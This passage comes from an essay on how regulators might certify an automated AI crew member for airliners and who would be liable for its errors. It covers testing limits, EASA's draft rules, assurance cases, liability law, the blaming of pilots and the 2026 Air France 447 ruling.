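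### Where testing runs out

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can confirm the failure rates that aviation requires of its most critical software. Writing several versions of a program and having them vote on the output doesn't avoid the problem. Multiplying the versions' failure rates gives a very low combined rate, but that rate is valid only if the versions fail independently, and confirming that they do would also take an impractical amount of testing.

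Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. An assessor who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees the program run for n hours without a failure should expect only about an even chance that it will run another n hours without one.

Simulation can't replace real flight as proof, because a simulator may leave out conditions that cause failures. Ten thousand simulators, each running at 100 times normal speed, would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. But suppose that one real flight hour in 10 million contains a combination of weather and faults that the simulators can't produce, and that the machine always fails when that happens. Its real failure rate is then at least a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic failure, however many hours it has flown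 in simulation without failing. Ruling out such gaps at the level of one in a billion would take real flight experience on the same impossible scale.

Mathematical proof can cover some of what tests miss. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that no finite set of tests can show that a neural network is correct across a very large range of inputs. Researchers therefore built a tool called Reluplex and used it to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system. Such a proof holds for every input in a stated region, but it covers only the properties someone thought to write down, and no one has a complete list of what a good copilot should do.

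### Approving the way software is built

Regulators have long approved conventional software without measuring its failure rate. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers write down what the program must do, trace each requirement through the design to the code, test every requirement, and check that the tests exercise the code thoroughly. This work must be more rigorous when a failure could do more harm. Alves and colleagues say the standard contains an implicit argument for safety, which has held up over decades of experience with familiar kinds of systems.

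Learned systems break the chain near its beginning. A neural network's behaviour comes from numerical weights, which a training program adjusts until the network gives good answers on a set of examples. Often there is no conventional requirement to trace, only the examples. The code that runs the network may be short and fully traceable, and a handful of inputs might exercise every line of it, but Alves and colleagues note that this reveals little about whether the weights contain the right knowledge.

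In SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a joint committee of SAE and another standards body, EUROCAE, reviewed the existing rules. Mark Roboff, then the committee's chairman, wrote in Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety* that the committee had found no clear way to certify neural networks under those rules.

EASA's approach is "learning assurance", which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data. Developers declare the conditions in which the system will operate (its operational design domain) and show that the training and test data represent them. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the agency's latest concept paper, EASA treats the declared domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Nobody can trace a given output to a specific requirement, but the developer can show that it arose in conditions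 the system was built to handle.

Covering those conditions takes a lot of work. One approach EASA suggests is to divide them into small boxes and check the data and the model's stability in each (*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, 2026). Dividing altitude, speed and wind into ten bands each gives 1,000 boxes. Ten such variables give 10 billion, and an automated copilot that listens to the radio and talks to the captain would have many more than ten variables.

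### Combining several kinds of evidence

Alves and colleagues recommend an assurance case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a machine that catches wrong altitude settings, the main claim might be that it does so at least as well as a second pilot. That depends on whether it correctly recognizes the controller's instruction, correctly compares it with the dial and gets the pilot's attention. Radio recordings would provide evidence for the first, a proof of the comparison software for the second, and simulator trials with tired crews for the third.

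Writing the argument down lets a critic attack a particular step. If all the recordings come from European airspace, for example, the manufacturer has to collect some from elsewhere or limit the claim to Europe. But there is no natural unit for measuring an argument's strength, so two competent assessors can read the same case and disagree about whether it is good enough. The manufacturer who wrote it also has an interest in having it accepted.

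Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues developed, puts part of that judgement into numbers. Suppose that, after studying the design, an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a machine will practically never fail in a certain way. The assessor then makes the least favourable assumption about the other 10 per cent, which is that the true failure rate is only just above the limit r, where a clean record is least likely to expose it. After n hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives

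confidence = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−rn)).

This reaches 95 per cent when rn is about 0.75, so the machine needs a quarter of the testing that the 3/n rule requires. A limit of one in a million takes 750,000 hours of testing, and a limit of one in a billion still takes 750 million hours, or 250 years for the fleet of 1,000.

The saving comes entirely from starting at 90 per cent. An assessor who started at 50 per cent would need rn to be about 2.9, which saves almost nothing. For conventional software, an assessor can base the starting figure on the record of earlier programs built in the same way. Learned systems in cockpits have hardly any such record, so the figure would mostly be opinion. A major software update also weakens the case, because the clean hours came from the old version.

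An independent monitor of the kind Alves and colleagues propose can reduce what the manufacturer has to prove about the learned part. If the monitor catches 999 of every 1,000 dangerous errors, the learned system can make one every million hours and the pair will still meet a limit of one per billion hours. The learned system then needs 3 million hours without a dangerous error instead of 3 billion. To prove the monitor's catch rate, engineers could feed it about 3,000 dangerous errors in a simulator and see whether it missed any. They would also have to argue that the errors were realistic and that the monitor doesn't tend to fail in the same situations as the learned system.

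Alves and colleagues mention another kind of monitor, which would compare the current situation with the machine's training examples and report when the situation falls outside them. A pilot would then know when to distrust the machine, but this would be less help to a pilot who has no one else to turn to.

### Giving the machine a check flight

Roboff argued for judging the machine as examiners judge a pilot. Examiners rely on ground school, flight training and a check flight, without measuring which neurons fire in the candidate's brain, and Roboff wanted equivalents for AI. Deciding whether the training data represent the real world would be like deciding what makes a good ground school, and setting requirements for the simulators and test procedures would be like designing a rigorous check flight.

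Alves and colleagues' plan for assessors to "check out" a machine in simulated flights rests on similar reasoning. They think only simulation, experiment and experience can validate a productive discussion between a pilot and a machine. There may be no other way to assess teamwork, because analyzing the code would not show whether the machine could change the mind of a captain convinced of a mistaken view of the situation, as human crew members failed to do on Air India flight 855 in 1978.

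A check flight tests only a small sample of performance. By the 3/n rule, 30 faultless exercises show only that the machine fails at most about 1 in 10 exercises of that kind. But a machine can take a much longer test than a person can. Three thousand faultless exercises would lower that limit to about 1 in 1,000, and the result would apply to every identical copy of the machine, while each human pilot has to be tested separately.

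More exercises don't help if they are all alike. Success in 3,000 engine failures may be weak evidence that an automated crew member can handle an electrical failure. Examiners can infer one ability from the other in human pilots because they have long experience with them, but assessors have no such experience with a new kind of machine.

Examiners could test whether a machine's skill carries over to unfamiliar kinds of emergency instead of assuming that it does. They would keep whole families of emergencies secret from the developer and compare the machine's results on them with its results on the families it had trained for. Some machines may do well, because large language models carry skills from one task to another far better than the narrow networks of 2018 did. But the sample size for this test is the number of hidden families. A machine that handled 30 of them could still fail in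 up to 1 in 10 kinds of emergency, and examiners would struggle to invent 3,000 different families. Each family also stops being secret once a developer has seen the results.

Parts of the pilot's examination make no sense for a machine. ASTM's *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control in the Age of Increasingly Autonomous*, a white paper from another standards body, asks how a rule about a pilot's eyesight should apply to a system that doesn't rely on human sight. It concludes that traditional training and licensing are no longer appropriate for functions that automation takes over, and recommends performance-based standards. For eyesight, assessors would have to identify the rule's purpose, such as spotting other aircraft, and test how well the system does it.

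The European Cockpit Association rejects the comparison with pilots more fundamentally. It said in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that "black box" systems, whose reasoning nobody can follow, are unsuitable for safety-critical work, and that a system's workings must be open to scrutiny after a failure. Pilots' brains are opaque too, but investigators can interview a surviving pilot and have a good idea of how people go wrong. A check flight helps them much less to explain a machine's mistake.

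A human pilot has hundreds of hours of real flying before a check flight, and a machine could build up a similar record. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's concept paper allows for "shadow operations", which gather data from real service. For instance, a machine could work out what it would do while two pilots fly as usual. A year of this on 1,000 airliners would give 3 million hours of evidence, more than enough to prove parity for a machine that makes half as many errors as the crew. The evidence wouldn't show how pilots respond to the machine's advice, since they would never hear it.

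### What the new European rules ask for

EASA's AI rules, proposed in November 2025, are still a draft. They cover Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which can act on their own while a person supervises. An automated crew member working beside a pilot would usually be Level 2. EASA expects the rules to "maintain the current level of safety", a goal for aviation as a whole that sets no performance standard for individual machines.

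EASA told Halldale that the draft would at first limit how critical an AI system's function can be, and would not let safety-related systems keep learning in service. Developers would train new versions on the ground and introduce them through a controlled process, so the system in the cockpit would be the one that assessors had tested. Organisations would have to define their own measurable performance indicators. A manufacturer could include the error rate of human crews, but in EASA's account it would not have to.

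The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is also unfinished. Roboff expected a means of certifying AI by the autumn of 2022. In August 2025, slides from SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114 (2025), the committee writing the standard, gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

Once published, ED-324 will mainly govern how developers work. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) calls it a "process standard". It keeps the familiar stage for building and checking the finished system and adds one for designing and validating the learned model. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) expects regulators to accept it as a way of complying with their rules. It doesn't compare the machine with a pilot, and the required performance still has to come from the safety assessment of the particular aircraft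 and function.

In June, EASA (2026) released a concept paper covering advanced automation, which it calls Level 3. The paper is non-binding guidance for future rules, and comments on it closed in August. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for Level 2 systems or for Level 3 systems that a person can override.

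In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) wrote that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". It suggested that authorities ask whether a model performs its intended function at "an appropriate level of performance", but didn't define "appropriate" or mention human crews as a benchmark.

The concept paper contains one idea close to the whole-crew standard. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that a system shown to make operations safer overall could earn a "net safety benefit" credit, which would lower the assurance it needs by one level. Developers could then prove their case less rigorously, but the system would still have to meet the same performance requirements. The credit would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, so a machine whose failure could bring down an airliner would need full assurance however many accidents it prevented.

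## Who answers for an error under each standard

An airliner is crossing an ocean with one pilot at the controls and the other asleep. The machine that should warn of a storm ahead raises no alarm, and the pilot, who is talking to a flight attendant about a sick passenger, doesn't notice the storm on the weather display. The aircraft flies into severe turbulence, which kills one passenger and injures twenty.

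Who answers for the missed storm depends partly on how regulators approved the machine. If they approved it as equipment, under something close to the ideal standard, the miss looks like a defect, which suggests the manufacturer is responsible. If the machine only had to match a competent pilot, the miss may be nobody's fault, because competent pilots sometimes miss storms too. If regulators relied on the crew as a whole, the pilot was one of the safeguards and may be blamed for failing in that role.

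### What the airline owes its passengers

On most international flights, the Montreal Convention of 1999 governs claims against the airline. If an accident on board kills or injures a passenger, the airline must pay proven losses up to roughly $200,000 (151,880 special drawing rights, a unit based on several currencies), whoever was at fault. Above that limit, the airline can avoid paying only by proving that neither it nor its employees or agents were negligent or otherwise in the wrong, or that somebody else was solely to blame.

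Suppose the dead passenger's family has lost $2 million. The airline pays the first $200,000 regardless. To avoid paying the other $1.8 million, it would have to show that it had trained the pilot properly, maintained the machine and used it within its limits, and that the pilot hadn't been careless.

If a human colleague had been watching the weather instead, the airline would also have had to show that this colleague wasn't careless. The law doesn't treat a machine as capable of carelessness, so replacing the colleague leaves the airline one fewer person's conduct to defend. That could make it easier to limit what the family receives. No airline flies this way yet, so courts haven't had to decide whether to treat such a machine's error as the airline's own.

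The family can also sue the manufacturer, and the airline can try to recover from the manufacturer what it has paid. The choice of standard matters most for these claims.

### When the error is a defect

Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product, often without the victim having to prove carelessness. This rule, called strict liability, is harsher than negligence, the rule for most injuries that people cause, under which a person pays only for acting unreasonably. *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) argues that American law probably already makes suppliers strictly liable when a computer injures someone while doing a person's job.

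The victim still has to show that there was a defect, and a single miss is strong evidence of one only if sound machines hardly ever miss. Suppose that one design in ten has a flaw that makes it miss 1 hazard in 10. If a sound design misses only 1 in a million, the probability that a machine which missed the storm has the flaw is

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.000001) ≈ 99.99 per cent.

If a sound design misses 1 in 100, as a human monitor might, the probability is

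(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 53 per cent.

A civil court usually has to find that a defect was more likely than not. On these figures alone, the family would win easily if regulators demanded near-perfection, but only barely if they demanded parity with the human crew.

Some American courts also require claimants to prove that the manufacturer could reasonably have used a safer design. Peck predicts that this requirement won't last long for automated vehicles, since it makes no sense to expect an injured person to examine and improve millions of lines of code. Expecting this makes even less sense when the system is a neural network.

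The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes such claims easier for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The definition of a product now includes software, according to a summary by the European Parliament, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer owes the victim just as much even if someone else, such as the pilot, contributed to the harm.

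The directive doesn't settle how good an automated crew member has to be. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer whose machine only had to match a pilot could argue that nobody was entitled to expect more. It may also have a defence if the science of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, although national law may exclude it. The defence could matter for strange errors that nobody knows how to find in advance.

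### Judging the machine as if it were a person

Abbott thinks strict liability discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines, because they would face more claims for a machine's error than for the same error by a person. Abbott proposes judging some machines by the rules of negligence instead. To qualify, a machine would have to be doing a job that a person could reasonably do, and its supplier would have to prove that it was safer on average than a person. A court would then compare what the machine did with what a reasonable person would have done, and disregard its design. Since a computer owns nothing, its manufacturer and others in the supply chain would pay if the machine fell short.

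In the storm case, a court would compare the machine with a competent pilot who had the same information. If the storm showed up only faintly and such a pilot could easily have missed it, the manufacturer would owe nothing. If the storm filled the screen, the manufacturer would probably have to pay, however good the machine's overall record. Abbott applies the same reasoning to software that outperforms doctors overall but is worse than they are at detecting lung cancer.

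Under the proposal, a machine would have to be safer than a person, not just equally safe, to avoid strict liability. The supplier could also become strictly liable again later. Abbott imagines this happening to a carmaker that predicts one death every 200 million miles, after victims show that there has been one every 50 million.

Abbott would eventually judge people by the machine's standard as well. Suppose someone driving at 40 miles an hour hits a child who ran into the road 150 feet ahead. Today the driver might owe nothing if a reasonable driver couldn't have stopped in time. Under Abbott's rule, the driver would have to pay if an automated car of the same model would have stopped in about 100 feet. Abbott compares this with how courts already treat drivers with slow reflexes or poor eyesight, who are liable if an ordinary driver would have avoided the accident, even if they did their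 best.

A pilot could then be at fault for missing a storm that no human would have seen. Abbott makes exceptions where no suitable machine was available, it cost too much, or there was an overriding reason not to use one, such as a legal requirement for a human operator. Aviation rules that require human crew would therefore protect pilots at first, but the exception would be harder to claim once regulators had allowed a machine to do the task.

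In time, courts would judge machines against other machines. Matching a competent pilot would then be only a temporary way to escape blame.

The main objection to Abbott's proposal is that some victims would receive nothing. Abbott concedes that they would find it harder to get compensation, but replies that most people would rather avoid an injury than improve their chances of being paid for one. An invented example from driving, where the Montreal Convention doesn't apply, shows the trade:

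| In one year | Human drivers | Machines under negligence | Machines under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People injured | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Injuries that a reasonable driver would have avoided | 60 | 25 | 25 |
| Victims compensated | 60 | 25 | 50 |
| Victims left with nothing | 40 | 25 | 0 |

Under the negligence standard Abbott proposes, 25 victims go unpaid who would have been compensated under strict liability. Negligence is still the better choice if strict liability would keep the machines off the road, because human drivers would then injure 50 more people and leave 40 unpaid. If companies would sell the machines anyway, strict liability is the better choice.

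Waymo has driven hundreds of millions of driverless miles under existing American liability rules, which suggests that those rules don't keep a very safe machine off the road. The case for relaxing them is even weaker for airliners, because an airline can install the machine and keep both pilots. Strict liability is also fairer, because a manufacturer can spread the cost of accidents over everyone who benefits from the machine, while a bereaved family has to bear it alone.

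Courts and legislatures can apply different liability rules to different machines. In an abstract that Robinette posted, the legal scholars Ken Abraham and Cathy Sharkey argue that negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation each suit different uses of AI.

### The pilot as the last safeguard

The pilot has legal duties whichever rule applies to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) quotes the American regulation, under which the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as ..." the aircraft's operation. According to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), courts have consistently upheld the pilot's responsibility while software is flying the aircraft.

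Holding the pilot responsible makes sense when the pilot can see what the automation is doing and correct it. Kathy Abbott, the FAA's senior adviser on cockpit human factors, said in an interview with Shorrock (2021), in *Flight Deck Human Factors and Digitalisation*, that anyone who holds the pilot responsible must also enable the pilot to do the job. An automated crew member could prevent this by locking out a pilot whom it wrongly classifies as incapacitated, and the pilot couldn't fairly be held responsible for what it does next.

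Under the whole-crew standard, a missed error may look like one pilot's lapse even when the pilots as a group have performed exactly as the approval assumed. Suppose regulators approve the machine on the assumption that pilots will catch 90 of every 100 errors it makes. If the machines in a fleet make 1,000 errors a year, the regulators are expecting pilots to miss 100 of them. A miss alone doesn't show whether the pilot was careless, perhaps watching a film, or had simply become less watchful beside a machine that is nearly always right.

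Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the operator similarly absorbs blame that would otherwise damage the technology's reputation.

The way regulators certify autopilots can shift blame to the pilot. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If it hands over on time and the pilot then loses control, the equipment has met its standard and only the pilot appears to have failed. Yet people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency, so the fault may lie in the plan to hand over control.

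Elish finds the same pattern in the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The press initially blamed human error, and operators did shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Soon afterwards, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking had been off while the software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

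Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation-therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it hadn't delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the operators had no way of knowing about the malfunction, and that investigators had spent months looking for the cause when the story became public. The pilot in the storm case is more exposed to blame, because the accident is sudden and a cockpit display showed the storm.

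Experiments suggest that the public may blame a machine less than a human when both make errors. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to assign blame for the death of a pedestrian hit by a car with two drivers, one of whom could be a machine. People blamed the machine less when it and a human had both made errors, but when only one driver had made an error, they blamed that driver more, whether human or machine.

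Liu and Du found the opposite bias in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022). People blamed automation that caused a crash more than they blamed a human who caused an equivalent one. The difference may arise because people have nobody else to blame when a crash has a single cause, whereas a human who also made a mistake draws attention away from the machine. Both experiments used imaginary car crashes. A professional pilot with formal authority over the flight might get even more of the blame than a driver does.

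Legislation can prevent some of this. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way an authorised vehicle drives itself, and makes a company responsible instead. The protection ends if the vehicle asks the person to take over and gives them enough time to do so. Aviation could adopt a similar rule for tasks that a machine has taken over, but regulators would first have to limit the principle that the pilot answers for everything.

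### Air France 447, seventeen years later

Elish also uses Air France flight 447 as an example, because news reports focused on the pilots' failure to understand what was happening after ice blocked the speed sensors. But on 21 May 2026, the Paris court of appeal (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) faults Airbus for rating the loss of the speed sensors as "major". In the court's view, a "hazardous" rating would have allowed regulators to ground the aircraft and require better procedures and training. The court also criticised Airbus for not displaying a message that explained the failure, not introducing a stall recovery procedure before the accident, and being slow to warn airlines. It found that Air France had trained its crews poorly and failed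 to learn from similar incidents in 2008 and 2009.

A severity rating of major assumes that the crew will have more work but will cope. The court faulted the manufacturer for underestimating the severity, even though the pilots also made errors. By the same reasoning, a company that tells regulators a lone pilot will catch what its automated crew member misses should answer for that prediction if it had good reason to doubt it.

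The court rejected the argument that the pilots' faults alone had caused the crash. A victims' association said the ruling had "rehabilitated" the pilots, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), and the French pilots' union SNPL (2026) welcomed it. Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The ruling doesn't mean the pilots flew well, since they had died and weren't on trial, and the court described each company's faults as an indirect but certain contribution to the crash.

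The verdict may not last. Airbus announced an appeal to France's highest court in *AF447 Flight* (2026), and Air France said it would appeal too. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) explains that a lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023 because it found some imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the crash. Even if the convictions stand, much of the blame will have fallen on the pilots' reputations for 17 years.

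### Can equipment be a member of the crew?

Some people object that the term "crew member" confuses the question of who answers for an error. Kathy Abbott told Shorrock, "You can't hold a piece of equipment responsible." The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* advises against personifying AI. In the agency's view, AI can perform autopilot functions, but it can't be a copilot or take part in crew resource management.

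The FAA gives two reasons not to think of AI as a colleague. People who do may imagine that it can bear responsibility, when responsibility should move from the human operator to the system's designer as automation takes over tasks. Pilots may also expect it to fail in the ways a human does. The agency wants pilots to understand that they can't reason or negotiate with it as they would with another person.

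The concern about responsibility is sound, but a machine can still hold a place in the crew while its designer, maintainer or operator answers for its work. A smoke detector can replace a night watchman, and people can compare how many fires each would miss without supposing the detector could be guilty of anything. The FAA accepts that AI may have some control over flight functions while being "not accountable for anything".

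The concern about pilots' expectations is harder to dismiss. Some researchers want a machine that can question commands and persuade a mistaken captain, which would require something very like reasoning and negotiation. AI systems can now hold such discussions, but they may still fail in very different ways from people. Airlines would have to teach pilots about those failures whatever they called the machine. The name "crew member" could also mislead the public, because a headline such as "Crew blamed for missing storm" would suggest human error even if a product had failed.

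Manufacturers and regulators can avoid much of this confusion by deciding who answers for each task before the machine enters service. In the storm case, the manufacturer could answer for the missing alarm, and the airline for how it trained and rostered the pilot and for using the machine outside its approved limits. The pilot would answer for carelessness, such as ignoring a clear warning, but not merely for being the last person who could have noticed the storm.
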